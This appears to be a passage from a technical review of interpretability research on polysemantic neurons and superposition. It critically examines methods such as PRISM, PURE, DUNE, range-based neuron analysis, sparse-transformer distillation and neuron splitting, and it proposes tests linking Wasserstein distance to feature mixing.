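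Other researchers have split neurons and then interpreted the parts. None of them chose neurons by Wasserstein distance or mapping difficulty, so their findings apply to Wasserstein neurons only by analogy. Two of the studies concern image-recognition networks, not language models, and are useful mainly because they split neurons in a different way.

### Five descriptions for each neuron

Automatic methods for interpreting neurons usually give each neuron one description. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gave each neuron five. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

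1. Run excerpts of web text, each 512 tokens long, through the model. Average the neuron's activation over each excerpt, and sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a separate model that places similar texts close together, and divide the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask what they have in common.

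OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but it received descriptions as different as quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

To test a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then compared the neuron's average activation on these texts with that on 1,000 unrelated ones. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen matching text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A useless description should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The table shows average scores for 60 neurons in each model.

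| Neurons and descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five | One description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL, with descriptions of random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 | |
| GPT-2 XL, with descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best score of the five descriptions, but taking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong. With only ten matching texts, a meaningless description's score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five would average about 0.61. Shuffled descriptions, taken from other neurons, scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's single descriptions. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, which still leaves a large difference.

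A neuron with one good description could be monosemantic, so the other four descriptions matter more. The table implies that these averaged about 0.60 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.49 for descriptions taken from other neurons. This is modest evidence that GPT-2 XL's neurons respond to more than one of the patterns described. In Llama, the other four averaged about 0.47, no better than chance.

PRISM measures polysemanticity by the average similarity between a neuron's five descriptions. For Llama, a neuron's descriptions were often almost as dissimilar as randomly chosen ones. Kopf and colleagues suggest that Llama's neurons respond to more diverse concepts than the other models' neurons do. But most of Llama's descriptions seem to be wrong, and wrong descriptions would also have little in common.

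### Topics or triggers

PRISM clusters the texts by their overall content, which may have little to do with what activates the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to determiners, as one of the Wasserstein neurons in Pythia seems to. Its top excerpts might include recipes, court rulings and football reports, and k-means would put these in different clusters. The neuron would then look polysemantic if Gemini added the topic to each of the five descriptions, but not if it just wrote "determiners" each time.

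Gemini tends to add context. One of the researchers labelled the clusters for each of six neurons without seeing Gemini's answers, and often named just a concept where Gemini also described its setting. The two agreed on clear cases. For one neuron, both gave units of time for almost every cluster, so the method can detect a single pattern across different topics. The researcher's ratings of polysemanticity also correlated highly with the automatic scores, but six neurons are too few to show how often the method goes wrong.

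Averaging over whole excerpts also favours responses to topics over responses to single words. If one token raised a neuron's activation by ten standard deviations, the average over 512 tokens would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. Random variation in that average would be more than twice as large, even if the tokens' activations were independent. A neuron that responds strongly to one rare word could therefore have top excerpts that don't contain the word.

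This may also be why PRISM did poorly on the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are zero on most tokens. The best of five descriptions scored only 0.57 for latents from GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for those from Gemma 2. Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE latents, but a test based on averages puts the latents at a disadvantage.

### A range of values for each category

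*Neurons Speak in Ranges* takes its meanings from datasets that people had already sorted into categories, so it has no clusters to label. One dataset sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology, another sorts texts by six emotions, and a third sorts encyclopedia articles into 14 kinds. For each neuron and category, the researchers collected the values the neuron produced on texts from that category and called the result a concept-conditioned distribution.

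Here a neuron is one entry of the residual stream, usually at the second-to-last layer. Most of the entangled neurons in Llama-2-7B were instead rows of the up or gate projection.

Within a category, the values roughly followed a bell curve. In Llama-3.2-3B, between 91% and almost 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, had distributions whose cumulative curve was never more than ten percentage points from a Gaussian's. Different categories had different means, so the researchers assigned each category $c$ its own range of the neuron's values,

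$$[\mu_c-2.5\,\sigma_c,\;\mu_c+2.5\,\sigma_c],$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation for that category. They then tried to make the model unable to recognise the category. In one version, they set the neurons most active for it to zero on every text. In the other, they set a neuron to zero only when its value fell within the range. They changed 30% of the neurons in Llama and 50% in GPT-2. The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percentage points.

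| Model | Dataset | Target category, whole neurons | Target category, ranges | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| | Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| | Encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 | News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| | Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| | Encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

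Zeroing only the values in the ranges removed the target category about as thoroughly as zeroing whole neurons, with less harm to the other categories. Llama also kept more of its general ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 with whole neurons. But the other categories in Llama still lost about half to two-thirds of their accuracy. Weakening the values in the range instead of zeroing them kept the loss in other categories below 30 points and often below 15.

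The side effects are large because the ranges overlap. If two categories have equal spread and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains 93% of the other's values. At 2.5 standard deviations it still contains half, and the categories separate almost completely only at about five. In Llama, 24% to 42% of the comparisons between categories overlapped by more than 75%, depending on the dataset.

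BERT, an older language model, had much less overlap. However, the researchers had further trained BERT and GPT-2, but not Llama, on these tasks. Training a model to sort texts into categories should push the categories apart just before the output, so the clean separation may be due more to that training than to how language models work in general.

### Several ranges, perhaps one meaning

Separate ranges don't imply separate meanings. If a neuron tracked how commercial a text is, business news would have high values, technology news middling ones and sports reports low ones. Each category would have its own bell curve and range, even though the neuron tracked a single property.

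Some of the examples in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* would fit such a scale. For one Llama neuron, technology news in the middle of the range was about computer chips. News near the top was about subscription plans and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and news near the bottom included a story about a gene and marathon running. A language model chose the themes after being given the category names and each text's position in the range, so the examples illustrate the idea but do not test it.

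The interventions can't show whether the separated inputs differ in meaning either. Nearly all the target category's values fall within its range, so zeroing the range affects that category almost as much as zeroing the whole neuron. Other categories have fewer values in the range, so zeroing it affects them less. The same would happen with the commercial scale.

The researchers also call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most active for more than one category. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top neurons for positive film reviews were also top neurons for negative ones. A neuron that responds to film reviews in general would meet this definition, as would one with large values on all text.

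### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Two inputs can produce the same output for different reasons, and no range of output values can then separate them. In an earlier example, "the" was $(10,1,0)$, "for" was $(10,0,1)$, and a neuron with weights $(0,1,1)$ gave 1 for both. Multiplying each weight by its input entry gives that entry's contribution to the output. The contributions are $(0,1,0)$ for "the" and $(0,0,1)$ for "for", so they easily distinguish the two inputs.

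Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this idea on ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks. They took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in the second-to-last layer. For each image, they estimated how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to the activation $A_k$ of neuron $k$:

$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

They then clustered the images by these contributions, usually into two groups. Each group stands for one "virtual" neuron, driven by its own set of lower-layer neurons.

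People named the groups by looking at the images. The systematic test used CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to pictures with similar content. The researchers cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and checked whether the vectors for crops within a group were closer to each other than to those in the other group. Clustering by contributions did better on this test than clustering by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, which also reflect parts of the image that don't affect the neuron.

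Some neurons' inputs split into plainly unrelated groups, such as printed letters and orcas, or badgers and the sauces on a hot dog. For others, the groups were variants of one theme. One neuron's images showed white spots, on dark round objects in one group and on birds' wings in the other.

Another neuron responded to both toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both are triangular. CLIP put the dogs and windmills in different groups, but grouping them by their contributions did not separate them. A human judge who saw only the objects might call that neuron polysemantic. Researchers once said the same of the neuron for cats and cars, which Cammarata now attributes to a shared V shape. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate inputs that look different to people or inputs that the model treats differently. The second matters for superposition, because features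 are properties that the network represents.

### Clocks and cauliflowers

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) also worked on an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, but went further and rebuilt it with separate parts. A channel in ResNet-50 is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image.

They looked for channels that mattered for at least two of the classes the network recognises. For each class, they averaged the contributions from the layer below, and counted the channel as polysemantic if the two averages had a cosine similarity under 0.5. For one such channel, which responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47.

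The researchers replaced each polysemantic channel with two new ones and divided its incoming connections between them. Connections that mattered mainly for one class went only to that class's channel. Both new channels received the remaining connections, and a third channel subtracted the duplicated contribution, so the network's output didn't change.

On new images of each class, the channel for that class was on average 114% or 125% as active as the original, while the channel for the other class was slightly negative (−9% or −21%). So the original channel receives its input for clocks and for cauliflowers largely through different connections.

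These results cannot show how common such channels are. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 by hand, after checking it against WordNet, a database of word meanings, so that nearly all the remaining pairs of classes had unrelated names. The method therefore leaves out pairs that are variants of one theme. It compares only two classes at a time and can't find features that have no class of their own, such as textures.

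### The number of parts depends on the method

None of these methods measures how many meanings a neuron has.

| Source | Parts per neuron | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| Kopf and colleagues | 5 | Fixed in advance |
| *Neurons Speak in Ranges* | 2 to 14 | Number of categories in the dataset |
| Dreyer and colleagues | 2, or up to 5 in further tests | Fixed in advance |
| Hesse and colleagues | 2 | One pair of classes at a time |
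| *DUNE*, image model | 1 to 8 in the published examples | Clustering settings |
| *DUNE*, language model | 19 to 24 in the published examples | Clustering settings |

A fixed number of clusters forces a split even where there are no groups. If points that follow a single bell curve are cut at the mean, two points on the same side are on average 0.66 standard deviations apart, and two on opposite sides are 1.60 apart. The halves look well separated, although the data have no gap. The effect is weaker for vectors with many dimensions, but k-means searches for the cut that maximizes it. In a test like the one with CLIP, the separation therefore needs to be greater than k-means would produce in data without groups.

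Too few parts cause the opposite problem, leaving different meanings in the same part. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron with three apparent meanings that two clusters couldn't separate. They also tried three, four and five clusters. The images within each cluster became more alike, but the clusters often moved closer together. They take this closeness as a sign that most neurons have roughly one meaning. Kopf and colleagues left the effect of the number of clusters to future work.

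*DUNE*, a later method by a group that includes Hesse, seems to avoid the problem. It also clusters contributions from the layer below, but it uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without requiring their number in advance. Random splits of the same neurons did much worse on tests of whether each part had a coherent meaning, so *DUNE*'s clusters are not arbitrary.

The number of clusters still depends on the minimum cluster size chosen for HDBSCAN, and a smaller minimum gives more clusters. The researchers adjusted that minimum, or the number of activations they clustered, so that their method produced about as many units as the SAEs they compared it with. The resulting count is useful for a fair comparison but doesn't estimate how many meanings a neuron has.

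In their small study of language models, they divided one neuron, an output of a down projection in Gemma 3 270M, into 24 parts, which included mathematical notation and everyday prose. Before the split, a single description had already scored 0.93 out of 1 at predicting when that neuron was active. They divided another neuron into the same number of parts, although a single description had fitted it less well, scoring only 0.64.

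A more informative procedure would start with one part and add another only if the addition improved predictions on new text. The descriptions would be written without knowledge of the test, and judges could then decide whether the descriptions were related.

### What the strongest activations miss

PRISM and PURE both start from the inputs that activate a neuron most. This is a particular problem for Wasserstein neurons, which often separate inputs other than these. Kong and colleagues' example neuron, for instance, mostly separated pairs of words that both gave it negative outputs. PRISM considers only positive activations when it describes a cluster, so its descriptions of such a neuron could omit what makes it unusual.

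The weaker activations are also harder to describe. Kopf and colleagues repeated their test in GPT-2 XL with excerpts from each quarter of the activation range. The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 for the top quarter but between 0.69 and 0.74 for the other three, not much above the 0.68 for random texts. Either a neuron's weaker activations have no simple meaning, or they have one that the method can't find.

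The definition of "active" can change which method scores best. In Gemma 3 270M, some SAEs beat *DUNE* on a test of predicting whether a unit was active when any activation above 1% of the maximum counted as active. When the researchers raised the threshold to 25%, *DUNE* beat every other method. *DUNE*'s parts respond weakly to a lot of text that has little to do with their descriptions.

The results also depend on which texts are searched. A search through web pages can miss a feature that occurs mainly in computer code, and the top examples from another collection might suggest a different meaning.

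### Unrelated parts and variants of a theme

Estimates for neurons in image models vary widely. Clustering gave a large improvement on the CLIP measure for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50. Dreyer and colleagues chose five neurons at random and judged three of them polysemantic by eye. In one configuration, *DUNE* split 673 of 768 neurons in DINOv2, another image model. These figures come from different models and count different things. A neuron can have two dense groups of contributions that are related in meaning.

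None of these studies gives a comparable share for language models. GPT-2 XL has neurons at both extremes: the one whose descriptions are as different as time periods and personal experiences, and the one that responds to units of time. The Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues examined look more like the units-of-time neuron, since each separates words by a grammatical property.

A good way to examine those neurons further would be to cluster their upstream contributions over the whole output distribution, including negative values, and do the same for ordinary neurons in the same layer. If the Wasserstein neurons had more unrelated groups than the ordinary ones, that would support the idea that they mix more meanings. If both kinds had similar groups, the irregular outputs would need another explanation.

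### Separate meanings and their cause

If researchers did find that a Wasserstein neuron responds to two unrelated features, with descriptions that predict its activity on new text, the neuron would be polysemantic, but they still wouldn't know why.

Hesse and colleagues mention two possible causes for channels like the one for clocks and cauliflowers. The network may have more concepts than channels, as in superposition, or its concepts may not line up with individual channels, as when perpendicular features are rotated. Random starting weights could also have given the two features the same channel. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* adds a cause specific to language models, which split rare words into pieces. The same piece can occur in unrelated words, so a neuron that detects it may seem to have several meanings.

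We can't tell from the size of the layer which of these causes is responsible. The layer with the clock and cauliflower channel has 2,048 channels, and the network recognises only 1,000 classes, so each class could have two channels of its own. The number of classes therefore did not force clocks and cauliflowers to share a channel. But recognising a class may depend on many features, such as shapes and textures, and the total number of features could well exceed 2,048.

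A clean split by upstream contributions is, if anything, evidence against Sawmya and colleagues' idea that crowded features make different inputs look alike. If a neuron receives two features through largely different connections, the layer below has already separated them in the part of the input that the neuron uses. The neuron then responds to both because its weights combine them. Its own layer could still have too few neurons for its features, but overlap in the input would not be why the neuron responds to both.

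Overlapping feature directions would not establish the cause either. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a model that represents rock, paper and scissors with the same triangle of directions that toy models use to fit three features into two dimensions. But the triangle here reflects how the three moves relate in the game, so a model might use it even if it had more dimensions available.

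## What experiments with known features show

Nobody has a list of the true features of a production language model, so researchers can only infer why one of its neurons responds to several things. Some researchers instead build networks whose features they know. They can then vary how many neurons the network has to represent those features and observe how the neurons respond.

Most such networks are toy models with artificial inputs, like the one that stores three features in two dimensions. A more realistic case is a small language model that processes ordinary English but has neurons with recognisable meanings.

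### One job per neuron

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The vectors that pass between its layers have 256 entries, and each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big),$$

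where TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets all the others to zero. On average, then, a neuron is active on about one token in a thousand. Whenever it is active, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Only seven other neurons can correct that vector if it doesn't suit the context, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

The layer's output for any token is a sum of eight vectors, and the researchers can look up which neurons supplied them, so the units are known. They separately tested whether each unit has a single meaning, using a score called AutoInterp. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the texts that activate the neuron most. Using only that description, it then tried to separate ten new texts that activate the neuron from ten that don't. The score is the share of texts it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

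| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

("Dense" here means that the model has no limit on the number of active neurons.)

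The researchers also examined 20 random neurons of the sparse model by hand and found a recognisable pattern in each. One responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises, and a third to the lesson that a character learns at the end of a story. The features are still only approximately known, since a score of 0.866 allows some mixing. The model also learned them under a severe constraint, and an unconstrained model might divide up the same stories differently.

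Part of the difference in scores may come from weak activations. TopK sets these to zero, so the test excludes them for sparse neurons, while the texts counted as active for a dense neuron can include some that barely activate it. Rescoring the dense neurons with only the eight largest activations kept for each token would show how much this matters. Korznikov and colleagues mention a related risk in an earlier architecture, SoLU, where lower activity can hide polysemantic neurons without removing them.

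The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicts text about as well as the sparse one with 8,192. Superposition theory predicts this kind of difference, because a model should need fewer neurons if its features can share them.

### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

Korznikov and colleagues used distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), to observe the sharing as it happened. The teacher was the middle feed-forward layer of the sparse model. The student had 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active. It trained only to match the teacher's output for each input, and did so well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

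The next step was to find out where each teacher neuron had gone. For a teacher neuron $t_i$, they averaged the activation of every student neuron over the tokens on which $t_i$ is active, and turned the averages into shares:

$$a(s_j\mid t_i)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_j\mid t_i\text{ active}]}{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[s_k\mid t_i\text{ active}]}.$$

If three student neurons had average activations of 3, 1 and 0 on those tokens, their shares would be 75%, 25% and 0%. The researchers defined shares in the other direction, $b(t_i\mid s_j)$, in the same way.

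About 20 student neurons account for 80% of a typical teacher neuron's shares, while about 150 teacher neurons account for 80% of a typical student neuron's shares. Korznikov and colleagues call this asymmetry the expected signature of superposition.

I don't think the asymmetry is informative, because it follows from the sizes of the two layers. If 8,192 teacher neurons have 20 links each, the 1,024 student neurons must have 160 each on average. In both directions, a neuron is linked to about 2% of the other layer. The concentration of the shares is better evidence. A random baseline lacked this structure, so the student seems to represent each teacher neuron with a particular small group of its own neurons.

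Student neuron 310 shows what the mixing looks like. Its four most influential teachers are:

- a neuron active on "own" that promotes parts of the body
- a neuron active on "they" that promotes verbs
- a neuron active on "together" that promotes "again" and "in"
- a neuron active on "upon" that promotes expressions of time, as in "once upon a time".

These are hard to see as variants of one idea. But this is a single chosen example, and the researchers give no interpretability score for the student's neurons as a group. The closest substitute is the score of 0.605 for the dense language model whose layers are the same size as the student.

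### Do the weights show the same mixture?

Two neurons can be active together without one containing the other, so Korznikov and colleagues also compared weights. For each student neuron, they took the average of all the teachers' weight vectors, weighted by the shares:

$$\hat w_j=\sum_i b(t_i\mid s_j)\,w_i.$$

The cosine similarity between this average and the student's actual weight vector was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled shares. The result was similar for incoming and outgoing weights.

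This is good evidence because the student was trained only on inputs and outputs, without access to the teacher's weights, and its weights still came to resemble a blend of the teachers it stands in for. But the paper's description of a student's weights as a linear combination of the features it encodes is too strong. A cosine of 0.60 means that the average accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the student's weight vector. The shares in the average also can't be negative, so it leaves out any feature that the student neuron's weights suppress.

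In a result that is harder to interpret, teacher neurons that are often active on the same tokens had more similar shares among the students than teacher neurons that tend to be active on different tokens. The total variation distance, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap, averaged about 0.29 for pairs often active together and 0.44 for pairs that tend to be active separately. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the student absorbs features that occur together into the same neurons. That would count against the simplest form of superposition theory, which predicts that a network will overlap features that rarely occur together.

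The measure would produce part of this result however the student represented the teacher neurons. If two teacher neurons were always active on the same tokens, their averages would come from the same data, and the distance between them would be zero even if the student represented them in entirely separate neurons. Activating one teacher neuron at a time and recording how the matching student neurons respond would avoid this problem.

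### Compression is one cause

The distillation supports a central part of the superposition account. The teacher's neurons mostly had one meaning each, but the student had an eighth as many neurons, and they had mixed meanings. So a shortage of neurons can produce polysemantic neurons in a layer that processes natural language. The weights of the mixed neurons also roughly match what superposition predicts.

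Inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons remains unsafe because, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes, rotation or chance can also make neurons polysemantic. The distillation has no control for these other causes. An obvious control would be a student with 8,192 neurons and no limit on activity, which would have room for a separate copy of every teacher neuron. If its neurons were just as mixed as the original student's, compression could not be the main reason for the mixing.

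The wide dense language model in the table is the closest thing to that control. It has as many neurons as the sparse model, and that number is enough for nearly every neuron to have a recognisable meaning, as nearly every neuron in the sparse model does. Yet the dense model's neurons score only 0.667, so extra neurons alone do not remove the mixing. Going from 256 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by 0.10, while limiting activity to eight neurons raised it by another 0.20.

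Superposition could still explain the mixed neurons in the wide dense model if that model has more features to store than the sparse one. In these experiments, loss fell as more neurons were active, so the wide dense model predicts text better than the sparse model of the same width. It may do so by representing many more than 8,192 features, but nobody has counted them. The mixing could also arise because ordinary training does little to favor one feature per neuron when a model can use any combination of neurons, whereas the sparse model's design does favor it. Since both explanations fit, the mixing is not evidence that the wide dense model has too few neurons for its features.

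### A test for sparse autoencoders

Researchers would normally count those features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The sparse model allows an unusually fair test of an SAE because its layer output is a sum of eight vectors from a list of 8,192, the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time.

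The true vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the closest directions the SAE had learned. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions would score about 0.23. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input instead of from the output itself, reached 0.709. The transcoder also did better with other settings and other ways of enforcing sparsity.

So an SAE can reproduce a layer's output quite accurately even if most of its directions are not the ones the layer uses. This is a problem for attempts to measure superposition in real models. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), for example, uses SAEs to estimate that a model would need between 1,065 and 1,186 dimensions to represent the features of Pythia-410M, slightly more than the 1,024 it has. Errors in the SAE's features could easily account for a difference that small.

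### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Distillation forces features together. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, by a group that includes several of the researchers behind the work on entangled neurons, tries to pull them apart. The method, unlike Sparse Expansion, keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed:

1. Train an ordinary network with one hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with two or more copies, and divide the original incoming weights among them so that each weight goes to exactly one copy.
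3. Give every copy the original outgoing weights, then delete the smallest weights in the network until the total is back where it started.
4. Continue training, and train the original network for equally long as a comparison.

The researchers first applied this to logic problems whose features they had designed. A typical problem has 32 on/off inputs, divided into eight separate groups of four called clauses. Each clause is a feature. The answer is "true" if all four inputs in at least one clause are on.

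A clause-based split of a neuron's weights keeps the four inputs of a clause together in one copy, while a random split ignores the clauses. In the main example, the original network had eight neurons and was right on 78.7% of new inputs. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% with clause-based splits and 88.7% with random ones.

The two kinds of split give the network the same number of neurons and weights, so the gap between them must come from which inputs stay together. This is the paper's best evidence that separating features helps. However, a clause-based split also gives the network part of the answer, because it rules out most wrong groupings of the inputs before training resumes. Nobody could do that for a language model without already knowing its features.

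### A task that eight neurons could have solved

The paper attributes the original network's poor accuracy to superposition. But the main example has eight neurons for eight clauses, so each clause could have its own neuron.

Weights that solve the task perfectly are easy to write down, using one neuron for each of the eight clauses. An input is between 3 and 3.5 when it is on and between 0 and 0.5 when it is off. Four inputs that are all on therefore add up to at least 12, while three that are on and one that is off add up to at most 11. A neuron that adds up its clause's four inputs, subtracts 11.5 and applies a ReLU is active exactly when the clause is satisfied.

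The original network did not find this solution, even after at least 1,000 passes through the training data. Its neurons mixed clauses because of how training went, not because of any shortage. The example is therefore closer to incidental polysemanticity than to superposition in the strict sense.

The paper's own measure of interference points the same way. It defines the capacity of feature $i$ as

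$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the vector that represents the feature. Capacity is 1 if a feature is perpendicular to all the others, and lower if it overlaps with them. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the total could be as high as 8. In a series of shorter training runs, the original networks averaged 3.9, compared with 7.0 after clause-based splits and 6.8 after random ones.

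Splitting reduces interference, and random splits reduce it almost as much as clause-based ones. But clause-based splits consistently gave better accuracy, so interference as this formula measures it can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also offer a theoretical argument for random splits. Call it a collision when one neuron receives all the inputs of two different clauses. In the original network, every neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses. If each neuron becomes $\alpha$ copies that see a random $1/\alpha$ of the inputs, the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of about

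$$\frac{1}{\alpha^{2k-1}}$$

for clauses of $k$ inputs. With two copies and clauses of four, that is a 128-fold reduction.

A random split may also separate the inputs of a single clause. The argument therefore assumes enough neurons that, for each clause, some copy still receives all the inputs. With eight clauses and two copies, a 95% chance of this requires about 41 neurons, but the main example has eight. By my calculation, about four in ten of its clauses would have no copy that receives all four inputs. Random splits still helped, so the network must be combining partial information from several neurons, which the theory does not describe.

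### When features outnumber neurons

Other experiments in the paper do involve a shortage of neurons. With eight neurons, the relative gain from splitting rose as the number of clauses increased, then levelled off at around 16 clauses. With eight clauses, the gain shrank as the number of neurons increased. Both trends are expected if splitting relieves crowding.

Splitting the network still helps when neurons are not crowded. In one version of the task, the network also learned its own representation of the inputs, and the researchers estimated from the trained weights which inputs belonged together. With 32 neurons for eight clauses, the original network scored 91.6% and the split networks scored 94.4% to 94.6%. Four neurons per clause should be plenty, so some of the benefit must come from something other than reduced crowding, such as easier training.

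The paper's larger tests use image classifiers rather than language models, and most of these classifiers have very small hidden layers. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The classifier received each photograph as a vector from CLIP. The column for overlapping inputs is a control in which each copy gets its own random selection of inputs, so two copies may keep the same weight and both may drop another.

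| Original neurons | Not split | Split, overlapping inputs | Split, separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

The gains were large for tiny layers and almost vanished by 128 neurons. They also grew with the number of categories. In layers of ten neurons, random splits added 0.8 percentage points with 40 categories and 5.9 with 100. If more categories mean more features, this again fits the idea of crowding.

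I'm not convinced by the researchers' argument from the control that width alone isn't enough and that copies need separate inputs to avoid collisions. With four or eight neurons, the control gets nearly all of the gain. It falls behind in wider layers, but it also discards trained weights. If each of two copies keeps a random half of the inputs, about a quarter of the original weights end up in neither copy. The collision argument also allows copies to share inputs, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't explain why separate inputs do better.

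The researchers also tried to guess the features. They grouped the inputs by similarities in the trained weights and kept each group together, as they had done with clauses, but on CLIP vectors this worked no better than random splits. Either the groups were not the real features or keeping features together matters less here. On raw photographs, some of the original networks stayed at chance accuracy (1%), while split versions reached up to 42%. A network at chance has failed to train at all, so interference between well-formed features probably didn't hold it back.

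The experiments show that splitting neurons can help without adding weights, probably in part because it reduces interference. They provide weaker evidence about whether the original neurons contained separate features, because the copies keep training after the split and can learn things the original neuron never represented. Sparse Expansion avoids this problem because its copies don't train further.

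### Small models and one missing measurement

All these networks are far smaller than the models in which entangled neurons occur. The sparse model handles only children's stories, and its neurons track surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. Korznikov and colleagues say it cannot represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge. They distilled only one layer, into student networks of one size, and all their language models started from the same random seed. Both studies use ReLU, which discards the negative values that seem to matter for Wasserstein neurons in newer models.

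A more serious gap for this question is that nobody appears to have measured Wasserstein distance (WD) or mapping difficulty (MD) in neurons whose mixture of features is known. Sawmya et al. and Kong et al. measured them only in trained language models. Neither study with known features reports them, although Linghao Kong and Nir Shavit worked on one of those studies and on both papers about entanglement.

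The result of such a measurement is hard to predict. Heavy mixing should lower WD, since even a sum of sparse features becomes more Gaussian as more are added, as Elhage and colleagues also note. But the sparse model's features are so rare that moderate mixing could raise WD. Suppose each feature is present on one token in a thousand, independently of the rest, and moves a neuron's output by ten times its usual spread.

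| Features that affect the neuron | WD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 150 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 |

A neuron with one rare meaning would have a WD about as low as that of the random neuron in Llama-2-7B, while one that mixed 150 such meanings, about as many as a student neuron draws on, would have a WD close to the entangled neuron's. This is the most favourable case for reading a high WD as a sign of mixing, but it is generous, because a student's 150 teachers don't all affect it equally, and a single property present on a tenth of tokens gives much the same WD as the mixture.

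Korznikov and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could test whether WD measures mixing. They would compute WD and MD for the 8,192 teacher neurons and for the neurons of a newly distilled student, using the weighted sums before ReLU and TopK. If the values were much higher in the student, and rose with the number of unrelated teacher neurons that each student neuron combines, this would be the first direct evidence that WD measures mixing. A second student, as wide as the teacher, would show whether the rise depends on compression.
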